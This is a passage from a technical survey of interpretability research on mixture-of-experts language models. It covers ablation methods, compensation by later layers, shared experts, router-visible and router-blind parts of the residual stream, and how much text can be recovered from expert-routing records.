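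Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least harm, found by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, so any extra harm from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should answer "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Zero ablation overstated a typical component's importance about ninefold. These components were attention heads and feed-forward layers in a small model, so the factor may be quite different for routed experts.

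Patching can also produce abnormal states, because a value that is normal in one run may be abnormal when combined with the rest of another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce internal states unlike those the model normally has. These states can activate pathways that ordinary inputs leave unused, which a researcher may mistake for the model's usual mechanism. Some divergence is harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) supplies test cases where the misleading interventions are already known, so researchers can check methods for detecting them.

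Random routing sends tokens to experts that may never have received similar tokens in training. The resulting harm combines the loss of a suitable expert with the effect of an unsuitable expert's output. Replacing the selected experts with those the router scored just below them should reduce this problem.

### Later layers that compensate

Removing a component often does less harm than its linear contribution would suggest. McGrath and colleagues saw this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and later feed-forward layers counteracted it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. They named this compensation the Hydra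 effect.

Ablation understates a module's importance when later layers compensate for its removal. In the example, the routed experts contribute 1.0 to the score. If later layers made up 70% of that, zero ablation would lower the score by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was partial and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head. They traced perhaps 30% of the compensation to the final normalisation. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalisation divides the stream by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows.

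Newer results suggest that normalisation isn't the main cause of the backup signal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) held the normalisation factors of GPT-2 small at their original values during ablation, and the score of the method for finding backup components rose from 0.941 to 0.983 out of 1. If normalisation had produced the signal, the score should have fallen.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation for compensation. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They then changed these neurons' signal in steps. At dose λ = 1 the signal had its normal value, at 0 it was neutral, and at −1 it had the value it would take for the opposite statement. Between these doses, the contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line,

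E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 later components they tested, and negative for 52 of those. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well.

On this account, the opposing components already oppose the signal in the intact model rather than switching on after an ablation, and the ablation removes the signal they were opposing. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Zero, mean and resample ablation then change the signal by different amounts that the researcher hasn't chosen, which helps explain why they give different results. The evidence comes from a single true-or-false task and a smaller test on GPT-2 small, and Ahmad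 and colleagues chose the components for their links to words about truth. Still, the evidence is a good reason to vary a routed output gradually instead of only removing it.

All four of these studies report on dense models, so the strength of compensation after changes to an MoE block remains an open question.

### Later routers that choose other experts

Measurement is further complicated in MoE models because replacing an expert at one layer changes the residual stream, and routers at later layers may then select different experts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how often this happens and how much it matters in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B. These models run eight routed experts per layer, from pools of 256 and 128 respectively.

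They gave both models 158 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. At the last token of the prompt, they replaced one running expert with an idle one that the router had scored highly, at one, two or three chosen layers. They then measured the change in the gap between the correct answer's score and its strongest competitor's.

One test used 24 of the questions and 32 combined replacements at two or three layers. Each replacement was run twice, once with later routers free to choose their experts and once with later layers held to their original experts. With free routing, at least one later layer changed its experts in 91.5% of cases in Qwen3.6 and 83.5% in Gemma4. On average, 3.18 later layers changed in Qwen3.6 and 2.27 in Gemma4.

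Holding the later experts fixed left the average effect at 91.2% of its original size in Qwen3.6 and 92.8% in Gemma4. Individual effects changed much more, some growing and others shrinking. In Qwen3.6, a replacement moved the score gap by 0.108 on average, and fixing the later experts changed that movement by an average of 0.058. In Gemma4 the figures were 0.401 and 0.123. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that later routing accounts for only 7–9% of the effect, as Xu and colleagues warn.

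These switches also make it hard to predict an intervention's effect from gradients instead of running the changed model. Gradients describe smooth changes, but the score can jump when a router swaps one expert for another. Xu and colleagues' best gradient method had an average error of 0.055 in Qwen3.6 with free routing, but only 0.0002 with later experts fixed. Using 20 gradient samples instead of five made almost no difference. When they added an estimate of the later switches to a gradient prediction, the error fell by 60–63% on Qwen3.6's three question sets and by 22–47% on Gemma4's. In their implementation, however, running the changed model and measuring the effect directly was much faster.

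The effects of separate replacements also weren't additive. When replacements were combined in Qwen3.6, the sum of their individual effects differed from the true effect by 0.048 on average, almost half the size of a typical effect. Summing each layer's measured dependence on its router therefore doesn't give the dependence of the whole model.

A path that bypasses one router can still influence the next. If later routing is free to change, a measurement includes effects that pass through later gates, whereas fixing later routing limits it to the effects that occur while later layers keep their experts. Researchers should report both figures, since neither can replace the other. Xu and colleagues measured two models, at three layers in each, and only for the choice of a single token, so the relative size of the two figures may differ when a model writes a longer answer.

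## How much of a layer's work do shared experts do?

A shared expert is the easiest bypass to test, because researchers can delete it from a trained model or train a model without one. The two tests give very different estimates of how much it matters.

### Deleting DeepSeekMoE's shared expert

Dai and colleagues removed the shared expert from their 2-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE model, which normally runs one shared expert and seven of 63 routed experts for each token. They ran an eighth routed expert instead to keep the amount of computation the same. The loss on the Pile, a large text collection, rose from 1.808 to 2.414, equivalent to a 45% fall in the probability of the correct next token.

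Running only four routed experts instead of seven raised the model's loss by about 0.06, to roughly the 1.867 of the GShard-style model in the same study. This was about a tenth of the increase from disabling the shared expert. Dai and colleagues conclude that the shared expert holds essential knowledge that the routed experts lack.

The finished model clearly depends on its shared expert, but replacing that expert with an eighth routed expert was an uneven swap. The shared expert's output enters the sum at full strength, whereas a routed expert's softmax share scales its output down. The eighth-ranked expert's share can't exceed one eighth, so it probably added much less to the residual stream than the shared expert did. The three routed experts in the other test also had the smallest shares among the seven.

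Deletion also overstates how much a model needs a shared expert, because the rest of the network trained with it in place. Training put little pressure on the routed experts to learn what the shared expert already supplied, and later layers adapted to receiving its output. A model that trains without a shared expert can store the same knowledge elsewhere. The GShard-style model has no shared expert and the same number of total and active parameters as DeepSeekMoE, yet its loss was only 0.059 higher, and some of that gap may come from its coarser experts. Deleting DeepSeekMoE's shared expert raised the loss ten times as much and left the model worse than a dense one with 0.2 billion parameters, which had a loss of 2.060.

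### Models trained with and without shared experts

Li, Ma and colleagues trained two models, each with 498 million parameters, of which about 121 million are active. Both have 66 experts in each MoE layer and run eight per token. Two of the eight are shared experts in one model, while the router selects all eight in the other. The researchers tested both models after 20%, 50% and 100% of training.

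They first zeroed one expert at a time and measured the rise in perplexity. At all three stages, removing a shared expert did far more harm than removing a routed one. Much of this gap could reflect how often the experts run. A shared expert processes every token, while an average routed expert processes six in every 64 tokens, or about 9%. Even if both kinds mattered equally for the tokens they process, deleting a shared expert would raise the average loss about eleven times as much as deleting a routed one.

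The next test replaced the router's choices with uniformly random ones, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this raised perplexity much less in the model with shared experts than in the one without. The harm from random routing grew steadily during training in the model without shared experts, but hardly grew between the 20% and 50% stages in the model with them. Li, Ma and colleagues interpret this as slower specialisation of the routed experts.

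This is their best evidence that shared experts make a layer less dependent on its router, because it is about the model's actual predictions, with the skip connection and all later layers in place. The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because random routing replaced all eight running experts in one model but only six in the other.

### How much can the router change a layer's output?

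Li, Ma and colleagues also measured how much a layer's output varies with the choice of experts. Let y be the sum of the shared experts' outputs and the gate-weighted routed outputs, without the skip connection. Their first measure compares y with the output the block would have if only one routed expert ran:

ExpertVar = (1/N) Σₑ ‖yₑ − y‖² / ‖y‖²

Here N is the number of routed experts, and yₑ is the sum of the shared experts' outputs and the output of routed expert e at full weight. For the second measure, they drew M = 256 sets of experts for each token, using the router's own probabilities, and calculated how far the resulting outputs yₘ spread around their average ȳ:

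RouterVar = (1/M) Σₘ ‖yₘ − ȳ‖² / ‖ȳ‖²

ExpertVar was lower in every layer of the model with shared experts, and RouterVar was lower by roughly a factor of ten. Both measures use squared distances, so a tenfold drop means typical distances were about 3.2 times smaller. The gap remained whether the team made the selection more random or less random. They conclude that shared experts dominate the layer's output, so the router's choices can change little of it.

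That may be true, but the formulas exaggerate it. Unlike Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, these models don't rescale the selected experts' gate weights to add up to one. With 64 routed experts, the six selected weights may add up to far less than one, while each shared expert's output is added at full weight. In a model without shared experts, small gate weights shrink the numerator and denominator of RouterVar equally and cancel out. In a model whose shared experts dominate, small gate weights shrink mainly the numerator, so halving every gate weight would cut RouterVar to about a quarter. Routed experts may learn to produce larger outputs to compensate, so the size of this distortion is hard to guess. DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE also leave their gate weights unscaled, so the result is more likely to apply to them than to DeepSeek-V3.

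ExpertVar has a worse problem, because it gives the single expert a weight of one. Suppose every expert, shared or routed, outputs the same vector a, so the choice of expert makes no difference, and the selected gate weights add up to 0.25. Without a shared expert, y is 0.25a and every yₑ is a, so ExpertVar is (0.75/0.25)² = 9. With one shared expert, y is 1.25a and every yₑ is 2a, so ExpertVar is (0.75/1.25)² = 0.36. The measure falls by a factor of 25 although the router has no influence in either model. Li, Ma and colleagues prove that N times ExpertVar is an upper limit on the relative change that any routing could cause, but their proof assumes gate weights that add up to one.

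Both formulas also leave out the skip connection. The next layer receives u + y, so routing's effect on it depends on how large the variation from routing is relative to the length of that sum. If shared experts made y 3.2 times as long and left the variation from routing unchanged, RouterVar would fall tenfold, even though the router still moved the residual stream by the same distance. A tenfold fall in RouterVar therefore doesn't show that the router's influence fell.

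### Why did running more experts help so little?

The same team then trained models of four sizes and varied the number of experts that run per token from six to ten. In the table, the gain is how much perplexity falls when ten experts run instead of six. The last two columns give the perplexity of models that run two shared and six routed experts, the first column for standard training and the second for MirrorMoE, the team's proposed training method.

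| Total parameters | Gain without shared experts | Gain with shared experts | Standard training | MirrorMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.23 | 0.29 | 54.78 | 51.77 |
| 498 million | 1.32 | −0.03 | 28.31 | 27.36 |
| 625 million | 1.08 | 0.58 | 28.46 | 27.84 |
| 2.4 billion | 0.87 | −0.03 | 21.17 | 20.50 |

The models with shared experts did better when six experts ran, but their advantage shrank or disappeared as the number grew. Their small gains from running more experts are surprising, because going from six to ten doubles their routed experts from four to eight. This may help explain the disagreement over whether shared experts improve training, since the answer may depend on how many experts run beside them.

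Li, Ma and colleagues explain the pattern as an exploration problem. During training, a router has to learn which combinations of experts work well, and running more experts increases the number of possible combinations. If shared experts make all combinations produce similar outputs, the router gets little information about which are better.

MirrorMoE reduces the number of combinations that matter early in training. If s is the list of router scores, it selects the experts with the highest values of

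p = (1 − ρ) softmax(s) + ρ softmax(−s)

where ρ starts at 0.4 and falls to zero by the end of training. The second term favours the experts with the lowest scores, so some of them get selected. But their gate weights still come from softmax(s) and are close to zero, so they add almost nothing. In effect, fewer experts run, and how many depends on the token. Once ρ reaches zero, routing is back to normal.

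MirrorMoE lowered perplexity at all four model sizes. On six common-sense reasoning tests, it raised the 2.4-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.2 to 46.9. Simply starting with fewer experts and adding more during training worked much less well. The better of two such schedules brought the smallest model's perplexity to 54.19, compared with 51.77 for MirrorMoE.

MirrorMoE made little difference in similar models without shared experts, lowering perplexity by 0.78 in the smallest and changing it by less than 0.1 in the other three. This is good evidence that it fixes something specific to shared experts. The evidence that the problem is too little exploration is weaker, because selecting experts at random to make the router explore more raised the smallest model's perplexity from 54.78 to as much as 55.74.

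The models with and without shared experts also had different batch sizes, which complicates comparing them. The batch sizes differed because the training software required a different number of GPUs for each kind, though both kinds trained on about the same number of tokens. Lower perplexity also doesn't show that MirrorMoE makes the finished model depend more on its router. The model's gate weights are more concentrated on a few experts, but only a test such as random routing could show whether its predictions depend on which experts the router chooses.

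### Do shared experts do the general work?

Developers often say that shared experts handle general knowledge and routed experts handle specifics. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, looked for this division in Qwen1.5-MoE. They also studied OLMoE and Mixtral-8x7B, which have no shared experts. They used prompts that the model must complete with a fact, such as "The capital of Canada is the city of".

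They scored each expert by how much its output raised the log probability of the correct answer w,

log p(w | u + gE) − log p(w | u)

where p is the probability the model would give if it turned the vector into a prediction at that point and skipped all later layers. By this score, the first 13 of Qwen1.5-MoE's 24 layers contributed only 6.1% of the total gain. But like a linear contribution, the score gives no credit for anything that later layers do with an expert's output.

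The team also switched off different combinations of experts in Qwen1.5-MoE and counted how often the correct answer was still among the model's ten most likely words.

| Experts left running | Answer in top ten |
|---|---|
| Shared only | 3% |
| Highest-ranked routed expert only | 0% |
| Shared and second-ranked routed expert | 4% |
| Shared and highest-ranked routed expert | 82% |
| Shared and four highest-ranked routed experts (normal) | 85% |

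These results can't be reduced to a simple percentage split of the work, because the shared expert's contribution depends on which other experts are running. Adding it gains 3 points when no other expert is running and 82 when the highest-ranked routed expert already is. The choice of routed expert also mattered greatly here, since the second-ranked one was almost useless in place of the first. Some of that difference may come from the second expert's smaller gate weight, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that shared experts leave the router with little to decide.

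In models without a shared expert, the effect of keeping only one routed expert varied widely, depending on how the model was trained. Mixtral normally runs two experts per token and had the answer in its top ten predictions 90% of the time, which fell to 86% with one expert. OLMoE normally runs eight, and its rate fell from 83% to below 20% with one expert but was 81% with three.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that shared experts do basic work, such as recognising Canada as a country, and routed experts refine the result, for example by linking Canada to Ottawa. The ablations don't show this, because they measure only final answers to factual prompts and don't distinguish a failure to recognise the country from a failure to find its capital. Expert 59 in layer 20 also doesn't fit this division neatly. It is a routed expert, but the team describes it as a generalist that extracts broad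 features, and it is among the most-used experts for capitals, languages and birthplaces.

They also argue that shared experts protect a model when routed ones fail. To test this, they blocked the ten routed experts that each model used most for a given kind of fact and measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and lower if it ranks further down. On capital cities, Qwen1.5-MoE fell from 0.71 to 0.40 and OLMoE from 1.0 to 0.76. The abstract reports a 76% drop for OLMoE, but 0.76 is the remaining score. The drop was 24%, smaller than Qwen1.5-MoE's. OLMoE did lose more on the other four kinds of fact in the main results. That might be because it has no shared expert, but it also has only 16 layers, compared with Qwen1.5-MoE's 24.

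### Routed experts that rarely switch off

If a router selected the same expert for every token, that expert would effectively be a shared expert. It would still appear in the routing record, but its entry would be the same for every token, so it would give no information about how the model treats tokens differently.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report that groups of routed experts, which they call standing committees, come close to this. They gave OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and sorted its 57 subjects into nine domains. In each layer, they averaged the routing weights at the last token of every question. They then found the experts that ranked in the top k in more than 80% of the domains, where k is the number of routed experts the model runs, and kept those with the best combination of high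 and stable rank.

In the highlighted layers, the groups had two to five members. The largest share of routing weight was 70.5%, which went to a group of four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Such groups formed in that model even though it also has two shared experts where it could store common knowledge.

The 70.5% is only slightly more than equal weighting would give. DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs six routed experts per token, so any four that always ran would take 66.7% of the weight if the six shared it equally. In Qwen3, which runs eight, a group of five took 67.0%, compared with 62.5% under equal weights. The interesting result is that the same experts run for mathematics, law and biology.

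Even this result may depend on the input text. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever the subject, so the experts may have been responding to the end of a question. Wang, Xu and colleagues checked this by giving DeepSeek-V2-Lite 1,000 passages of web text in ten languages, which they sorted into four groups. They again found small sets of one to four experts with 12% to 66% of the weight, but the experts were mostly different. Of the 14 layers that appear in both lists, eight have one expert in common and six have none. The committees seem to be specific to one kind of input.

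The researchers also tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite depends on these experts. They blocked one layer's group at a time and gave its routing weight to the remaining experts. MMLU accuracy fell from 39% to 12% for layer 2, 9% for layer 10, where the group was a single expert, and 3% for layer 26. These are large drops for so few experts, especially since two shared experts were still running.

With these experts blocked, the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions, up from 3%. Among the questions it answered, it was right 19%, 14% and 5% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had only lost knowledge should do about as well as guessing, so blocking these experts probably disrupted how it writes an answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with blocking random experts or others that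 run equally often. Without that comparison, we can't tell from this test whether the committee matters more than other experts.

### Why a router keeps picking the same experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer an explanation based on the router being linear. If two tokens have vectors u and u′ and R is the matrix of router weights, then

‖Ru − Ru′‖ ≤ ‖R‖ ‖u − u′‖

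where ‖R‖ is the most that R can stretch any vector. Similar vectors must therefore get similar scores, and usually the same experts. The researchers prove a tighter version that concentrates on the directions in which a model's vectors vary most, and they confirmed the pattern in five models. The reverse doesn't hold, because the router is blind to part of each vector.

On this account, a committee forms because the inputs have something in common, which could be sentence structure, question format or some internal computation of the model. The experts in the committee don't need any general skill. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest this explanation for the standing committees but didn't test it directly on those committees.

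Load balancing should work against such groups. Suppose each token's vector is μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ differs between them. The researchers show that, in a simplified model, minimising the load-balancing loss makes Rμ nearly the same for every expert, so the common part stops affecting the choice of experts. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, but not in two models that balance their experts without such a loss. Balancing over varied training text could still leave a committee for a narrower kind of input whose common part differs from that of text in general, such as the last token of an exam question.

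A committee's routing weight doesn't measure its causal effect, whatever produces the committee. An expert with a gate weight of 0.1 and an output of length 5 adds a longer vector to the residual stream than one with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 1, and neither vector's length determines its effect on later layers. Average gate weights were also a poor guide to importance in Engmann and colleagues' ablations.

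Expert usage can also change between reading a prompt and answering it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used almost the same experts in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b. In the last two layers, they then kept only the 12 of 32 experts used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but substantially on the answers that followed. A routing record of the prompts alone would have made the other 20 experts look dispensable, even though removing them made the model worse at predicting the answers.

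## What does the residual stream carry that the router does not read?

A model without shared experts still has a skip connection around every MoE block. The router bases its choice on only a small part of what that connection carries, and researchers have begun to study the rest.

### A network as a sum over paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, described a residual network as a collection of paths. At each layer, information can go through the layer or around it, so two layers give four paths and n layers give 2ⁿ. The output of two layers is

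x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

In a residual network, half of all paths skip any given layer, so deleting that layer leaves them intact. A network without skip connections has only one path, and deleting a layer breaks it.

Veit and colleagues deleted layers from image classifiers. Deleting any one layer of VGG, which has no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network made of 54 modules, deleting one module barely changed the error, except for the few modules that shrink the image. Deleting ten modules leaves only one in 1,024 paths through the network, yet the error stayed around 20%. They concluded that the network behaves like an ensemble, a group of largely independent predictors whose results are combined. Most of the gradient during training came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

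The sum over paths is exact for gradients, but only a picture for the values themselves. F₂ receives x and F₁(x) already added together, and a nonlinear function of a sum isn't the sum of the function's values. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, use a split that is exact. For two layers, it gives

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x) + [F₂(x + F₁(x)) − F₂(x)]

The term in brackets is the change in the second layer's output caused by the first layer. It exists only when both layers run. For a larger set of layers T, the part that requires all of them is

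C(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) H(S)

where the sum covers every subset S of T, |S| is the number of layers in S, and H(S) is the result of running only those layers. Adding up C(T) over all possible sets of layers, including the empty set, gives back the network's output.

Half of these terms leave out any given MoE block, but that doesn't mean half of the computation bypasses it, because terms can differ greatly in size and can cancel.

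### Do language models build on earlier layers?

Some recent studies suggest that the layers of a language model work like an ensemble, with each adding its own small correction to the stream and depending little on the others. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, a dense model. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one, but it had much less effect on what later layers computed and hardly any on predictions for later tokens. The second half of the network seems mostly to refine the prediction of the next word. Most of these measurements used only ten maths problems.

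*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar under-use of depth in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula for loss to about 200 models and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Averaging many similar layers with independent errors would produce this pattern, but other mechanisms can too, and the researchers relied on small artificial networks to choose between them.

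Kim and Lim's results are harder to fit with the ensemble view. They measured C(T) for groups of two to six neighbouring layers in seven dense models. C(T) was larger relative to the output of the group's last layer at the end of training than at the start, in all 35 combinations of model and group size. Subtracting C(T) from the stream during a run always did more harm than subtracting a random vector of the same length. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, subtracting C(T) multiplied perplexity by 809, while subtracting the random vector multiplied it by 2. In Amber-7B, the factors were only 1.8 and 1.05.

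A random vector is a weak comparison, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it mostly misses the few directions that later layers use. The subtraction also leaves the stream in a state that training may never have produced. Still, the results are good evidence that neighbouring layers depend on one another. This is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' findings, since a layer can make a small correction that still depends on its neighbours' outputs.

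This dependence between layers is one cause of the interaction that makes it hard to assign a fixed share of the output to the paths around a block.

### Splitting the stream exactly

The content a router can't use is much easier to define. Ye and colleagues split the vector u into a router-visible part v and a router-blind part b by applying a singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, to the router's weights R.

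1. Write R as AΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one, and the matching entries of Σ, called singular values, measure how strongly each direction affects the scores. Keep only the directions with a singular value above zero.
2. Form the projection P = VVᵀ, which keeps the part of a vector along those directions and removes everything else.
3. Set v = Pu and b = u − Pu.

Suppose a token's vector is (3, 4, 5) and the router scores two experts using the weights (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The scores are 3 and 7. Both scores depend only on the first two numbers, so v is (3, 4, 0) and b is (0, 0, 5). Changing the 5 to 500 would leave both scores the same.

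Models have far fewer experts than residual stream dimensions, so a router can read only a small share of the directions. Among the six models Ye and colleagues studied, the maximum share ranges from 1.1% in gpt-oss-20b to 6.3% in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Most models normalise the stream before the router scores it, and the split is exact only for the normalised vector. If b is longer before normalisation, the model divides the whole vector by a larger number, which shrinks every score by the same factor. The router still picks the same experts unless it adds a bias, but a softmax gives them more equal gate weights.

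Second, v includes every direction that affects the scores even weakly, but in practice routers rely on much less. Ye and colleagues found that router weights tend to be largest for the vector's largest entries, with an average correlation of about 0.6. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the top-scoring expert from some of the vector's entries. In the layers they list, a probe given only the largest 2% of entries was right 31–78% of the time, compared with at most 6% for a random 2%. The visible part is therefore probably longer than its share of the dimensions suggests.

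### What do probes find in each part?

Ye and colleagues ran the six models on about 2 million tokens of web text and trained separate probes on v and b. The table shows roughly how often the probes identified the top-scoring expert.

| Part of the vector | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | 99% | 35% |
| Router-blind | 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% is a check on the method, since v determines the scores. The 35% shows that the visible part contains quite a lot of information about the next layer's choice, although the blind part contains more. Guessing at random among 32 to 128 experts would be right at most about 3% of the time, so Ye and colleagues understate the result when they describe it as almost no information about the next layer.

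They interpret this as a hand-off, in which each expert transforms content its own router cannot read into the signal that the next router will use. The skip connection offers a simpler explanation. It carries this blind content, b, to the next layer, where a router with different weights can respond to directions the previous router could not read, even if the expert did nothing to them.

The same problem affects the evidence that the visible part is rewritten from layer to layer while the blind part is stable. Cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was mostly 0.75 to 0.90 for the blind parts and much lower for the visible parts. But each layer has its own router, so the comparison is between projections onto different directions. If a vector in Qwen3 stayed the same between two layers whose routers responded to unrelated random directions, its visible parts would have a similarity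 of about 0.06 and its blind parts about 0.94. The measured gap shows that neighbouring routers respond to different directions, but it can't show that experts rewrote the signal.

Xu and colleagues' expert replacements showed that experts have some influence on later routers, but most later layers kept the same experts, presumably because the rest of the stream was enough to determine the choice. However, replacing one expert out of eight is a small change, so this doesn't settle how much of the next router's signal comes from the experts before it.

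Ye and colleagues also used probes to look for a token's language, identity and position in the text. In every layer of all six models, the blind part contained more information about these features than the visible part, with the largest gap in the middle layers. They conclude that through most of the network, routing depends on a more abstract function rather than on surface features.

The blind part also has about 15 times as many dimensions as the visible part in Qwen3 and 89 times as many in gpt-oss-20b, which gives a probe more chances to find any given feature. Ye and colleagues don't report a comparison with random sets of directions as small as the visible part. If such a set contained as little about language as v does, size alone would explain the result, rather than anything special about routing.

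### Does the model use the blind part?

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In the table, for example, the blind part predicts the current expert 67% of the time, although it can't influence that choice. It can predict the choice because b and v tend to vary together from token to token.

The selected expert receives both parts, so it could make heavy use of b. The findings of Zhou and colleagues on which neurons contribute most in each field are consistent with this. If the fields differed only in how much they used each expert, the neurons within an expert would keep the same order for every field. The overlap between the top neurons for fields d and c would then be

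(1/k) Σₑ min(nₑ(d), nₑ(c))

where k is the total number of top neurons and nₑ(d) is how many of them are in expert e for field d. The actual overlap was too low for routing alone to explain, so the order of the neurons within an expert must also depend on the field.

This still doesn't isolate what the router does not read, because the neurons may be responding to detail that the router reads but the routing record omits. Ye and colleagues leave open whether their split carries over to the model's behaviour.

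A researcher could test directly whether the selected experts use the blind part, b, by giving them the visible part of one token's vector with the blind part of another's. The skip connection would still carry the first token's full vector. The choice of experts and their gate weights at that layer would stay exactly the same, so any change in the model's output would come from the experts' use of b. Choosing two similar tokens would reduce the risk of creating a combination that never occurred in training.

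### How much can a routing record hold?

The record also has a limit in bits. A router that selects k of n experts can make C(n, k) different selections, the number of ways to choose k items from n. One selection can therefore hold at most

log₂ C(n, k)

bits. For OLMoE, which chooses 8 of 64 experts, this is about 32 bits per token per layer, or 513 bits over its 16 layers. The vector at a single layer takes up 32,768 bits if each of its 2,048 entries is stored in 16 bits. Recording the gate weights as well would raise the limit, by up to 128 bits per layer at the same precision.

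gpt-oss-20b selects four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, so its selections can carry at most 363 bits per token. The actual information is lower, partly because routers use some selections far more than others. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) measured how often each selection occurred and lowered the limit to 206 bits. This is still an upper limit, because it ignores that the choices at different layers are related.

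A few hundred bits can hold important information, since identifying one of the 201,088 tokens in gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary takes fewer than 18. Nuriyev and Kulp trained networks to recover text from lists of selected experts, without gate weights or any other internal values. Given one token's selections from all 24 layers, a simple network identified the token 63.1% of the time. A transformer given the selections for 32 tokens together correctly identified 91.2% of tokens in text it had not trained on.

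This limits the claim that routing ignores token identity. The two studies are compatible, even though both cover gpt-oss-20b. The first and last layers, where Ye and colleagues found more surface information in the visible part, may supply much of the information the decoder uses. Small amounts from the middle layers can also add up, and the transformer can use neighbouring tokens to fill gaps. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't test their networks with only some of the layers.

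Recovering the text from the routing record doesn't explain what the model did with it, and researchers usually have the text already. Anyone with the exact text could run the model again and obtain every internal value, including those the router doesn't read, but they couldn't tell from the routing record which values affected the answer.

### Reading the path instead of the expert

The routing paths that Ye and colleagues plotted for the colon cover only one token. To test whether paths also group different tokens by meaning, they ran gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text and recorded the top-scoring expert at each layer from 8 to 16. This list of nine experts is the token's expert path.

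Tokens that shared a path often had related meanings. One group contained "Exhibition", "Showcase" and Chinese words for an exhibition. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald.

To check whether this structure comes from the visible part, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters at each layer using the visible part v, the blind part b or the full vector, and grouped the tokens that stayed together across the nine layers. They then counted the different tokens among ten samples from each group. Groups based on v averaged 4.3 different tokens, compared with 1.1 for b and 1.4 for the full vector. At least 95% of the groups of each type passed an automated test of whether they made sense, but those based on b did so trivially because they were mostly repetitions of one token.

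This is the best evidence in the study that the visible part captures a token's function. Unlike the probe comparison, it can't be explained by b having more dimensions, because the smaller part gave the more interesting groups. But a small set of random directions might also blur token identity and mix similar tokens together, and Ye and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions here either.

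It is less clear how much of a model's routing such paths can explain. With 32 experts and nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so sharing the same path is a very strict test of similarity between tokens. Ye and colleagues say their examples represent thousands of coherent groups, but they don't say what fraction of all tokens belongs to one. The paths also include only the top expert at each layer, while gpt-oss-20b runs four.

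Routing can also separate the meanings of a word. The model in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* has 1,024 experts per layer, and 86% of the experts it chose for the token "bank" differed between text about rivers and text about finance. The few experts used in both cases mostly handled grammar. This result covers one word in a model with unusually many experts, so it doesn't show how common such separation is.

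### Can people describe when an expert runs?

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to describe routing in words. It proposes that an expert serves a collection of narrow, mostly unrelated topics, which would explain why nobody has found a good one-line description of an expert. Sending unrelated topics to the same expert may help the model, because topics that rarely occur together interfere less.

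RouterInterp starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few entries from a long list of learned directions, called features. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name. The method then measures how close each expert i is to being selected,

mᵢ = sᵢ − τᵢ

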